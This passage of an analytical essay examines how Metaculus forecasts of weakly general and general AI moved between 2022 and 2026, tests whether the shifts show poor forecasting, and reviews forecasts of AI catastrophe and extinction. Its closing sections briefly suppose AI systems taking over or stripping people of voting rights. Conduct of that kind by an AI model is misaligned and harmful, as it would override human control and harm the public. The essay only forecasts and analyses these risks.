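|---|---|---|---|
| Early April to 21 April 2022 | Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 | October 2042 to January 2032 | 10.7 |
| 21 April to 19 June 2022 | Gato | January 2032 to January 2029 | 3.1 |
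| 19 June to 9 December 2022 | ChatGPT, in the last ten days | January 2029 to October 2027 | 1.2 |
| 9 December 2022 to spring 2023 | GPT-4 | October 2027 to January 2026 | 1.8 |

On 12 April 2022, Leong reported that the median had dropped six years to 2036. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), another post on Alexander's blog, reported that it had reached 2033 by 18 April and called the move the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. The post linked the move to OpenAI's new image generator DALL-E 2, Google's large language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, from Google's sister company DeepMind. Chinchilla suggested that developers could get better results from the same computing power by training their models more efficiently.

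*The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* tracks the forecast date starting the next day. The date was November 2032 at about two in the afternoon, 14 June 2032 before five o'clock, and 6 February 2032 by the following morning.

Gato, which DeepMind announced in May, was a single neural network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. It did none of these especially well. But the question requires one unified system, and some forecasters, including David Johnston, had doubted that anybody would bother to build one that handled both language and games. In a thread that Jotto999 (2022) started in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Johnston said that his forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and that he moved it to 2026 in response to the news of Gato.

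Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who took part in the same thread, thought the community should have moved its forecast sooner, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

ChatGPT had a surprisingly small effect on the forecast. The median was already in 2028 at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so the release can account for about a year of the shift at most. The diarist checked on 9 December and concluded that ChatGPT had changed the forecast little, if at all.

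GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Ten days later, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put weakly general AI a little over two years away, around the middle of 2025. The Decoder's figure from about the same time was January 2026. By either figure, the median date was about two years earlier than it had been in December, a somewhat larger shift than the one between June and December.

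The median for the general AI question moved more erratically. It fell from mid-2057 in spring 2022 to June 2036 in July, then rose to July 2043 by September. It had fallen again to March 2038 before the GPT-4 release brought it down to the early 2030s. The seven-year rise between July and September came without any obvious bad news for AI, which suggests that the July median had fallen too far.

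### What caused the fall

The question's public history shows that the April drop began within days of the new papers. That timing fits the obvious explanation, that forecasters learned something about AI. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* still described the size of the drop as strange, because forecasters had gone from expecting AGI in 20 years to expecting it in ten, although four or five developments in the previous decade had seemed just as exciting.

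Alexander also thought the forecast might have moved because of a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research. At the start of April, Yudkowsky had announced on LessWrong, which many Metaculus AI forecasters read, that he expected AI to arrive fairly soon and probably kill everyone. The announcement contained little new about dates, but it frightened people. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which members of a close-knit group treat each other's alarm as evidence. Nobody can test this from the question's history, because Yudkowsky's post and the papers appeared in the same week.

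It's also unclear whether the median moved because existing forecasters changed their minds or because new ones arrived with earlier dates. Basil Halperin, who also replied to Leong in 2022, asked this question. He had only one crude measure, the growth in the number of forecasters from 284 to 354 in a month.

Recent forecasts count for much more in the median, so a 25% increase in forecasters can shift it substantially. If those 70 newcomers all forecast after everyone else's last update, they held about 87% of the weight and almost entirely determined the published date. They could therefore have produced the April drop even if no existing forecaster had changed their forecast, but the same figures are compatible with most of the regulars updating that week. Telling these explanations apart would require the individual forecasts, which Metaculus staff such as nikos have used in research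 but which don't appear on the question page.

Some evidence suggests that experienced forecasters also changed their predictions. Johnston had a forecast on the question before Gato and changed it. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked users to predict what date for AGI the site's top forecasters would give two years later. It closed on 26 April 2022 with a median answer of May 2035 and a lower quartile of May 2031. The correct answer was June 2030. This question opened before the general AI question existed, so it presumably concerns the weakly general one, whose public median was then March 2029. If so, the top forecasters' date was only about a year later than the public's.

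The later forecasts also count against the idea that panicky visitors caused the drop. If the newcomers had simply been wrong, the regulars should have moved the weakly general AI date later again over the following months, but it kept getting earlier. The date for the general AI question did move later again in September, so the idea may fit that question better, at least in part.

Recency weighting explains how fast the date moved, but not why anyone predicted an earlier one. With equal weights, 70 newcomers among 354 forecasters would have held 20% of the total, and the date could have dropped by nearly 11 years in three weeks only if a great many regulars had come back to update their forecasts.

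People tend to forget that forecasts also moved because forecasters changed how they read the criteria. This was part of the reason for Johnston's move, since Gato made it much more likely that someone would build the type of system the question describes, whatever it implied about machine intelligence. When Leong's post appeared, Ryan Carey pointed out there that the four tasks were "already almost solved" and fell well short of automating all human work. Anyone who read that and then looked at the criteria had a reason to choose an earlier date without learning anything new about AI.

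The question's new name may have had a similar effect. Alexander's blog described the question as about the "first AGI" in February 2021 and about "weakly general AI" by 18 April 2022. People who forecast from the title alone would expect a weaker system sooner. Comparing the exact date of the renaming with the history of the median could test this.

The general AI question was not renamed in this way, and its criteria had no loophole for a system like Gato, because they still required a robot to build the model car. Yet its forecast date fell further. This is the best reason to think that new evidence, or at least a new mood about AI, caused most of the change on both questions. The new forecasters and the weighting of forecasts then made the change abrupt.

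It is also disputed when the forecast date began to move earlier. In the discussion of Leong's 2023 post, the writer gwern said the date on the general AI question had moved later until about December 2021 and earlier after that. That turn came too early for PaLM or DALL-E 2 to have caused it. Another participant replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month, and mentioned chain-of-thought prompting (having a language model write out its reasoning), which was attracting attention around then.

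Two trend lines in the same discussion are a good warning about extrapolation, because the dates they predicted have both passed. Gabe M fitted a straight line to the general AI medians and found that they were getting earlier by 5.5 years per year, so the forecast date would meet the current date in October 2025. A line through only the data from 2022 onwards gave a rate of 16 years per year, and the two dates would meet on 31 October 2023.

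### Later dates in 2025

The Metaculus median for general AI moved from 4 April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 by 30 October. The date moved more than three years later in about eight months, so the shift reflected a change of opinion as well as the passage of time. The upper quartile moved even further, from 2038 to 2045.

The cause is harder to identify than in 2022. The news stories that Metaculus displayed beside its AGI questions that October gave conflicting views of how soon AI would advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, while Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, thought AI agents would take a decade to actually work. About 300 people also joined the question between February and October. Their forecasts would have had nearly all the weight in the combined forecast if none of the earlier forecasters had returned to update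 theirs.

The median date for weakly general AI also moved later, by almost exactly as much time as had passed. It was about 23 months away in January 2025 and 24 months away on 20 June 2026, when Metaculus showed 23 June 2028. Leong had already found it a little over two years away in March 2023.

A forecaster can produce this pattern without changing their mind about AI. Suppose they think there is a 29% chance each year that some system will meet the criteria. They will then always see a 50% chance within two years, so their median date will move one year later for every year that no system does. The remaining tests may fit this assumption, since they depend on someone deciding to teach a model Montezuma's Revenge or to hold a Loebner-style contest, and nobody has to do either in any particular year.

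### Earlier dates in 2026

The general AI median stayed around the start of 2033 for the first half of 2026. It was April 2033 on 26 February, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and seven months earlier, September 2032, on 15 March. The number of comments on the page stayed at 650 between those dates, so the forecasters who moved the median seem not to have explained why.

The "key factors" that users vote on are a poor guide to people's reasons for their forecasts. In Longterm Wiki's copy from March, a war over Taiwan had 84 votes as a factor that would speed up the arrival of AGI, and more reliable AI agents were listed among the factors that would delay it. Either the labels were reversed or many voters misunderstood them.

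The larger move came after 20 June. The next available reading dates from some time between late July and late October. By then, the Metaculus median for general AI was 8 November 2030, more than two years earlier than on 20 June, and the median for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027. The weakly general date was now about one year away, and clearly less than two years away for the first time since at least the beginning of 2025.

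The release of GPT-6 Astra in September is an obvious possible explanation for that reading if it dates from October, but can't be the cause if it dates from July. An October date would also mean that forecasters gave more than a 25% chance that weakly general AI had already arrived, because the lower quartile was 23 September 2026. The rules allow such a backdated answer.

Interest in the weakly general question grew. It received 52 comments in the eight months before 20 June and 65 in the one to four months after. The general AI question received only 16 in the second period, although its median moved much further.

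In early December, the general AI median was 15 April 2030. Metaculus listed a 10 November blog post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", among the key factors, but most of the fall had happened before then. The median was only 11 days later than in February 2025, although it had moved three years later and returned in between. Because the date was nearly the same, the forecast time until AGI had shortened from five years to less than three and a half.

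### The gap between the two questions

Before the 2022 drop, the two medians were about 15 years apart. In the second half of 2026, the gap was just over three years. Some gap is expected because the general AI question has a harder Turing test and requires a robot to assemble the model car.

A third question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), asked for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people. Such a system could presumably assemble a model car, so general AI should arrive no later than superintelligence. Yet the forecasts have seemed to put general AI later every time.

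| Date of reading | From weakly general to general AI (difference between medians) | From weak AGI to superintelligence (median forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | About 10 years | About 10 months |
| March 2023 | About 8 years | 3 years 7 months |
| October 2025 | 5 years 8 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | 3 years 2 months | 2 years 4 months |

Christopher King raised the problem in a comment on Leong's 2023 post. When someone answered that the questions had different criteria, King replied that even under those criteria, the step to superintelligence should take at least as long as the step to general AI.

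Part of the explanation is that the median of a total wait is not generally the sum of the medians of its stages. Suppose a forecaster thinks weak AGI is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, and that superintelligence is equally likely to take a further one, two or nine. Each stage has a median of two years, but the median for the whole wait is ten years, not four, because a long delay at either stage makes the total long. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years.

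The real forecasts have long tails of this kind. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance that superintelligence would take more than 50 years after weak AGI. Adding the 2026 medians gives a superintelligence date of January 2030, ten months before the general AI median, even though superintelligence should come after general AI. Combining the full ranges that the quartiles suggest, and assuming the two waits are independent, gives a median date for superintelligence around the end of 2031, a year after the general AI median.

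The assumption is doubtful, however. If weak AGI arrives quickly, AI progress is probably fast, so the next step should be quick too. The more closely the two waits are linked, the closer the answer gets to the simple sum, and the contradiction returns. The 2026 figures are consistent if the link is fairly weak. The late-2022 figures are much harder to defend because they imply ten years for one step and ten months for a longer one.

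Leong noted that the two AGI dates are for when the systems become publicly known, while the third question's date is for when superintelligence is created. A company could therefore have a superintelligent system before anyone announces that it can build the car. But a credible statement from the developer is enough to settle the general AI question, so the difference in wording should add months rather than years.

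The forecasts might also make more sense if forecasters imagined superintelligence as good at thinking but poor at physical tasks. However, in October 2025 they expected a superintelligent "oracle" 22 months after weak AGI, compared with 33 months for superintelligent AI in general. They seem to distinguish the two kinds, which makes it less likely that the 33-month forecast covers only thinking.

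The simplest explanation may be that different people are answering each question. The superintelligence question had 357 forecasters in the second half of 2026, about a fifth as many as either AGI question. People who seek out a question about superintelligence probably expect faster progress than those who answer only the famous ones. The three medians could then conflict even if each forecaster's own views were consistent. Metaculus could easily check this by recalculating all three medians using only the people who answered all three questions.

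## Whether the large shifts show poor forecasting

In April 2022, the median date for weakly general AI moved almost 11 years earlier in about three weeks. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of bad forecasting. His argument has three steps:

1. A rational forecaster's beliefs don't move in a direction that the forecaster could have predicted. Someone who expects to be more confident next month should be more confident already.
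2. The Metaculus date moved in a predictable direction, because anyone who understood AI could see that it was too late.
3. The forecasters were therefore handling evidence badly.

### Yudkowsky and his critics

On 18 April, Yudkowsky wrote that a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability) spends life watching others slowly reach the same conclusions six years later, while the better Bayesian's own beliefs follow a "random epistemic walk". He wondered whether Metaculus would give a saner forecast if it predicted what its own forecast would be in three years. On 12 May, after another fall, he said the latest news hadn't changed his own view.

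Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says that nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market drops. On this view, forecasts make a track record only if the forecaster publishes them in advance, words them clearly enough that people will agree on the outcome, attaches numbers, and makes enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had no such record on Metaculus.

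Yudkowsky had said that he avoided specific years because he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and because he thought AGI dates were bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky couldn't know how good his intuitions were without testing them. Short-term questions may reveal little about thirty-year judgement, but someone who does badly on three-year questions is unlikely to do better on thirty-year ones.

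Yudkowsky had at least said, before the medians fell, that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". That was earlier than the crowd's median on the general AI question, which was still mid-2057 in spring 2022. But according to Jotto999, the April remark was about the weakly general question, where the median was already in the 2040s. "Well before 2050" was too vague to show that he disagreed with that crowd.

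Yudkowsky defended himself in the comments under Jotto999's post. He said his April remark had implied that the date would move again within three years, and that it had done so within a month. Eli Tyre replied that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, pointed out that a big fall was easy to predict because the date was so volatile. Artifex gave an 80% chance that the general AI median would fall by five years within the next three, and an 85% chance that it would rise by five years. Both moves had happened before GPT-4 came out.

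The crowd's move towards Yudkowsky also proves little. Suppose a crowd correctly gives ten events an 80% chance each, and a critic gives them 95%. If eight happen, the crowd will have moved towards the critic eight times, but the critic will have the worse Brier score, 0.183 against 0.160.

Zack Davis offered a kinder reading. In his view, AlphaGo's 2016 win over a top Go player had convinced Yudkowsky that deep learning works, and Metaculus forecasters reached the same conclusion only after seeing the models of 2022. Kokotajlo believed his AGI forecasts were better than Metaculus', but he thought it reasonable for people who didn't know the AI literature to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky, since neither man had much of a track record.

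Yudkowsky made one relevant bet, with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it 16% and Christiano 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability, it doubles the odds favouring his view of AI progress over Christiano's. A failure would have lowered those odds by only 9%. Christiano had warned that the result would be mostly noise.

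### Why a median date can drift

The principle in Yudkowsky's argument is a theorem about probabilities, and the number that everyone was watching on Metaculus was a date.

For a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2035, a rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Only the average has to stay the same. Suppose a forecaster at 30% thinks the next big model has a 20% chance of being impressive enough to raise the forecast to 70%. If it isn't, the forecast must fall to 20%, because 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% is 30%. The forecaster therefore knows in advance that the forecast has an 80% chance of falling.

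The theorem also depends on what the forecaster knows. If Yudkowsky understood something that most Metaculus users didn't, he could have foreseen the fall even if they had reasoned perfectly from what they knew. This defense of the users is weaker if the information was public, as Kokotajlo said the components of Gato were. But the date had moved later during 2021, so anyone who extrapolated that trend would have bet the wrong way.

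A median date can drift even if nobody makes a mistake, as it does under a constant hazard, where the chance of AGI per unit of time, λ, never changes. The probability that AGI still hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−λt), which falls to one half when

t = ln 2 / λ

A median wait of two years therefore means λ = 0.35, or a 29% chance each year. Until AGI arrives, the median date moves one day later each day. The table shows the forecasts of someone with this belief from the start of 2027.

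| Date | Chance that AGI has arrived by now | Median date if it hasn't | Chance of AGI by 1 January 2029 if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 0% | January 2029 | 50% |
| 1 July 2027 | 16% | July 2029 | 41% |
| 1 January 2028 | 29% | January 2030 | 29% |
| 1 July 2028 | 41% | July 2030 | 16% |
| 1 January 2029 | 50% | January 2031 | 0% |

The last column falls steadily, but the expected change in the forecaster's probability is still zero. There is a 29% chance that AGI will have arrived by the start of 2028, in which case the probability will be 100%, and a 71% chance that it won't have, in which case the probability will be 29%. The weighted average is 50%, the same as at the beginning.

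The median date drifts later on average, even counting the cases where AGI arrives. Over a short time dt, AGI arrives with probability λdt, and the median date drops by 0.69/λ to the present. Otherwise, the date moves later by dt. On average, the median therefore moves about 0.31 days later per day. The mean date does not drift, because it drops by 1/λ when AGI arrives, which on average exactly cancels the delay.

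The median date recedes faster if forecasters don't know the yearly chance of AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains a model in which each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. In the simplest version, which initially treats all values of the chance as equally likely, the median wait after n failed years is n + 1 years. The wait is 21 years after 20 failures and 22 years after 21, so the median date moves two years later for every year that passes without AGI.

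Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI drifted as it would under a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of arrival in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. That drift could therefore have happened without any forecasting error. During 2025, the forecast date for general AI moved later too quickly for either model to explain.

Ruling out dates that have already passed leaves only later ones, so the passage of time alone can only move the median date later. A move to an earlier median, like the one in 2022, must therefore have another cause.

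### How much evidence a ten-year fall needs

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds that AGI comes by a given date are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI comes by that date than if it comes later. When a median falls to what used to be the lower quartile, the probability for that date rises from 25% to 50%. The odds rise from 1:3 to 1:1, so the shift requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.

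A large shift in a forecast date can result from modest evidence. If Metaculus forecasters had given about a 25% chance of weakly general AI by January 2032, the April 2022 fall in the forecast date needed evidence with a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4. Someone who suspects that a coin has two heads gets a ratio of 2 from seeing it land heads once and a ratio of 4 from seeing it land heads twice.

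A new AI model could plausibly provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose advances as striking as PaLM come once a year if AGI is near and once every three years if it is far off. Each such advance then triples the odds that AGI is near, and each year without one roughly halves them. A rational forecaster's date would move gradually later in quiet periods and drop suddenly after big releases, much as the Metaculus date did in 2021 and 2022. It would move later again if the advances stopped, but Gato, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all arrived within a year.

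The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about people who became much more worried about AI after trying models like GPT-4. That makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to get so much better so soon.

A rational forecaster should also make such a move only so often. The chance of ever rising from probability p to a higher probability q is at most p/q. For example, suppose forecasts that started at 25% reached 50% more than half the time. Since half of the events given a 50% chance should happen, more than 25% of all the events would happen, and the starting forecasts would have been too low. A rational forecaster at 25% could therefore have up to a 50% chance of one day reaching 50%. The size of the April fall was not extraordinary, though its speed was.

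### Testing for too much movement

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin developed a test for whether people change their minds too much. They measure movement by adding up the squares of the changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). They prove that, on average, a rational person's movement equals the reduction in their uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

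One of their examples is the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads, which starts at 25%. Half the time, the first toss is tails and the probability drops to zero, for a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 world events between 2011 and 2014. They found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. Prices on Betfair, a large sports betting market, moved only about 5% too much. Individual forecasters therefore tend to overreact, but combining many people's opinions may remove most of the excess movement.

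Nobody can run this test on a median date alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of average forecasts, however volatile, could be very likely for a rational person, so the tester also needs to know how uncertain that person was. Medians have the same problem, because they can jump when a crowd is split.

A tester would instead have to take the probability of AGI by one fixed date from each day's curve. The surviving medians and quartiles allow a rough version of this test for weakly general AI by late 2029. The probability was about 25% in February 2021, just over 50% in July 2022, 75% in early 2025, 60% in June 2026 and 75% a few months later. The squared changes between these readings add up to about 0.17. A rational forecaster who starts at 25% should expect a total of 0.19 over the whole life of the question. Under one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, the total would have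 to exceed about 2.3 before a tester could reject rational updating with 95% confidence.

The crowd passes the test easily, but many bad forecasters would too, and one unfinished forecast history is almost useless for telling them from good ones. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, some people treated every piece of evidence as about 20% stronger than it was. With 100 complete forecast histories, the test detected them 62% of the time. With ten, it detected them 10% of the time, while mistakenly flagging about 5% of rational people.

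The test is even worse at detecting a bad starting point. When simulated people handled their evidence correctly but began at 60% instead of 50%, the test detected the error only 6% of the time with 100 histories. If Metaculus forecasters had started with dates that were much too late, as Yudkowsky thought, this test would almost never show it.

More questions would help. Augenblick and Rabin suggest relying on their main test only when total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total would take about 16 questions that start at 25%. But questions about AGI all react to the same news, so 16 of them would provide much less information than 16 unrelated ones.

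Taking more readings of the same question can inflate its measured movement, because random errors look like changes of mind. If each reading has an independent error with variance σ², each new reading adds 2σ² to the movement on average. On Metaculus, one source of error is who happened to forecast last. If this shifts the probability by about two percentage points, independently each day, a year of daily readings adds 0.29, more than the movement a rational forecaster would expect over the question's whole life. Real errors last longer than a day, so the true figure would be lower.

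*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used the same test on AI agents, along with a simpler one that compares each change in a belief with the belief before it. For a rational agent, the two should be unrelated. If high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the agent is overreacting, and the opposite pattern means that it is too attached to what it already believes. Random errors distort this test too, because a reading that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one.

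### Too late, too jumpy, or a different crowd

If statistics can't settle the matter, the best evidence is what happened after the fall and who was forecasting.

If the old dates were simply too late, forecasts should not have moved back toward them. The forecast for weakly general AI did not, and it moved even earlier in each of the next three periods up to spring 2023, which suggests that forecasters had been too slow to use the evidence they had. This pattern is weak evidence on its own, because four moves in a row would go the same way one time in eight if moves earlier and later were equally likely.

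Even an early arrival wouldn't prove the old forecasts unreasonable, because in February 2021 the crowd already gave about a 25% chance of arrival by 2029. It would be stronger evidence of poor forecasting if the crowd had regularly underestimated progress across many AI questions from the same period that have since resolved.

Overreaction should lead to a rebound, and the seven-year rise in the general AI median between July and September 2022 looks like one. But turnover among the forecasters could also have caused it.

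To check whether newcomers or earlier forecasters caused the drop, Metaculus could recalculate the April 2022 median using only people who had forecast before the drop. If their median stayed in the 2040s, newcomers caused it. The calculation should include earlier forecasters who never returned to the question. People are more likely to return when they have changed their minds, so counting only those who returned would exaggerate how much the earlier forecasters moved. Even if newcomers caused the drop, they may have been right.

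Yudkowsky was probably right that the old date on the weakly general question was too late. It's much less clear that he was right about the reason, because a crowd can start from a bad estimate and still respond sensibly to news. The sharp swings on the general AI question in the summer of 2022 are better evidence of poor forecasting than the April drop he mocked.

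## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and human extinction

People calculate Metaculus's best-known figure for AI risk by multiplying the forecasts on three questions from its Ragnarök series. Besiroglu began the series in October 2018 to cover the dangers of AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change and nanotechnology.

### A risk figure made from three questions

The table shows the latest available forecasts from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*.

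| Question | What it asks | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Will the number of people fall by at least 10% within five years, at some point before 2100? | 33% (October 2025) |
| Cause | If such a catastrophe happens, will an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" be the cause? | 25% (June 2026) |
| Severity | If AI causes a catastrophe, will the population fall by 95% or more? | 30% (June 2026) |

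Multiplying the population and cause forecasts (0.33 × 0.25) gives about an 8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Multiplying that by the severity forecast gives a 2.5% chance of near-extinction.

The thresholds are very high. A 10% fall in the world's population today would mean more than 800 million deaths. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a hypothetical war in the 2030s that kills 600 million people, about ten times as many as the Second World War. That war alone would not reach the 10% threshold. Near-extinction requires the population to fall by 95% within 25 years, which would leave about 400 million people.

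Small errors compound when forecasts are multiplied like this. If all three forecasts are ten percentage points too high, the correct probability is 0.23 × 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.7%. If all three are ten points too low, it is 0.43 × 0.35 × 0.40, or 6%.

Metaculus forecasters disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe. In August 2025, the middle half of the answers to *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) ran from 10% to 60%. On whether AI would be the cause of such a decrease, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) showed a range of 10% to 66.6% in late 2024. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges together, and then the high ends, gives a chance of AI catastrophe between 1% and 40%.

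The severity forecast has been especially unstable. It was 68% in October 2024, when Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* page also listed 30% for population and 37% for cause. The three forecasts multiply to 7.5%, three times the latest result. The severity forecast fell to 22% by August 2025, and Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) had it at 30% that autumn. Meanwhile, the number of forecasters grew from 226 to 309. Because newer forecasts carry more weight, the 83 newcomers could have more than halved the headline risk even if nobody else changed their forecast.

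Multiplying medians or averages from separate questions can also hide the views of worried forecasters. Suppose half of a crowd answers 60% to all three questions and the other half answers 10%. The worried half's answers imply a 21.6% risk and the other half's imply 0.1%, so the average risk is about 11%. Averaging the answers to each question first gives 35% for each, and multiplying those averages gives only about 4%.

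The forecasts for different causes aren't always consistent with each other. At one point, Metaculus users' probabilities for seven possible causes of a catastrophe added up to 132%. If a catastrophe can have only one main cause, the total should be 100%, and scaling the forecasts down to that total would have reduced AI's share from 34% to 26%.

In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Besiroglu multiplied the forecast probabilities for each danger, using the Metaculus Prediction, a now-retired aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with good records. The estimated chance of near-extinction from AI rose from 1.56% in June 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023, when it was about twelve times the estimate for all the other dangers combined.

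### Extinction and life after AGI

*Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) had 1,800 forecasters and a community prediction of 1% in October 2025. This is compatible with a 2.5% chance of near-extinction from AI, because humanity might well recover from a fall to below 400 million people. On another question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of such a fall. Multiplying 2.5% by 22% gives roughly 0.5%, which is below the 1% prediction.

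The 1% is harder to reconcile with *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), where 142 forecasters gave 2%. Metaculus users expect AGI to arrive decades before 2100, so their forecast for extinction by 2100 should be nearly 2% or higher. The difference could be due to rounding or to different people answering the two questions.

Readers who see only the median can wrongly conclude that most forecasters agree the risk of extinction is tiny. In October 2024, when the post-AGI extinction question had 70 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. For both to be true, the higher half of forecasts must have averaged at least 25%.

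Metaculus opened this question for a July 2024 "focus week" on what the world will look like five years after AGI. Most of the other questions that week assumed people would still exist. According to Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026, forecasters gave a 35% chance of universal basic income and expected a population of 8.79 billion, somewhat more than today. In an earlier reading of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024), 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance of fewer than 5 billion people.

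The staff member who announced the focus week in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* personally put the chance of doom at around 60%. They advised readers to defer to the community prediction on short-term geopolitics, but to examine forecasters' reasoning before trusting some of the long-term predictions.

Forecasts of existential risk are much higher. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, such as lasting rule by AI. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) splits the risk by when AGI arrives. In late 2025 the forecasts were 50% if AGI arrived in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099.

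The question grew out of *Forecasting thread* (2022), where one participant estimated the risk for each period, weighted it by the chance of AGI arriving then, and got about 50% overall. Metaculus' own numbers allow a rough version of the same calculation. In October 2025, its users gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by October 2028, a 25% chance that it would arrive between then and June 2033, and a 25% chance that it would arrive between then and June 2045. Multiplying each 25% by the lowest risk that applies in that period gives 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 28% + 0.25 × 16%, or 23.5%, before counting arrivals after June 2045.

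In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, Michael Dickens compared earlier forecasts on these questions and thought they contradicted each other. The forecast for extinction was then 0.3%, while those for existential risk ranged from 9.3% to 50%. Outcomes in which AI takes over but leaves people alive would help explain the gap. But for forecasts of 1% for extinction and 23.5% for existential catastrophe both to be right, at least 95% of existential catastrophes from AI would have to leave some people alive in 2100. It seems more likely that people who answer a detailed question about existential risk are more worried than those who answer the well-known one about extinction.

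### Why extinction breaks the scoring

Nobody would be alive to receive a score for correctly predicting human extinction. One commenter on the extinction question pointed out, half joking, that the best strategy is therefore to enter the lowest probability the site allows.

The joke is mathematically sound. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of extinction and considers entering either 10% or 0.1%. These are the baseline scores, ignoring the averaging over time:

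| Forecast | Score if humans survive | Score if they don't | Average, counting both | Average, counting extinction as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | +84.8 | −232.2 | +53.1 | +76.3 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −896.6 | +0.2 | +89.9 |

A proper scoring rule depends on forecasters caring about their score in every outcome. Once extinction wipes out the penalty, the dishonest answer wins.

A reply to Besiroglu's post argued that the incentive to cheat hardly matters for a question about 2100. To benefit, a forecaster would have to be alive and still care about the points, and Metaculus would have to exist. One participant in the thread estimated the chance of this at about one in 10,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the reward for cheating. Another thought forecasters had a better chance of living that long. The incentive is stronger for questions with closer dates.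 The post-AGI extinction question closes at the start of 2036, when most of its forecasters could still be collecting points.

A lack of past cases is probably a bigger problem than cheating. People can't learn from earlier human extinctions, and ordinary forecasting gives them little practice with tiny probabilities. In 2020 Metaculus didn't accept forecasts below 1%. If events that a forecaster rates at 1% actually happen 3% of the time, there is still about a 20% chance that no more than one of 100 such events will happen, which would make the forecaster look well calibrated.

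When people have no score to worry about, they may also use a forecast to send a message, such as entering a high number because they want governments to act on AI or a low one because they think the subject is silly. It is hard to know how many do this, but the forecasts can be easy to move. Linch, an active Metaculus user whom Dickens quotes, believed that a single comment had arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%.

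### Ways to get feedback sooner

One approach is to forecast events that would come before a catastrophe. Karger and colleagues recommend groups of early-warning questions, each closely linked to the long-term danger but only weakly linked to the others, so that every answer adds new information.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their minds about the risk from AI, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would shift their own forecast of AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular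 ones.

One of the best questions covered several ways AI systems might take away people's rights by 2030, such as preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. It scored 3.55%, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions, on a scale where 100% means learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The sample was only eight people, but the result suggests that forecasting sites could learn more about AI risk by choosing different questions.

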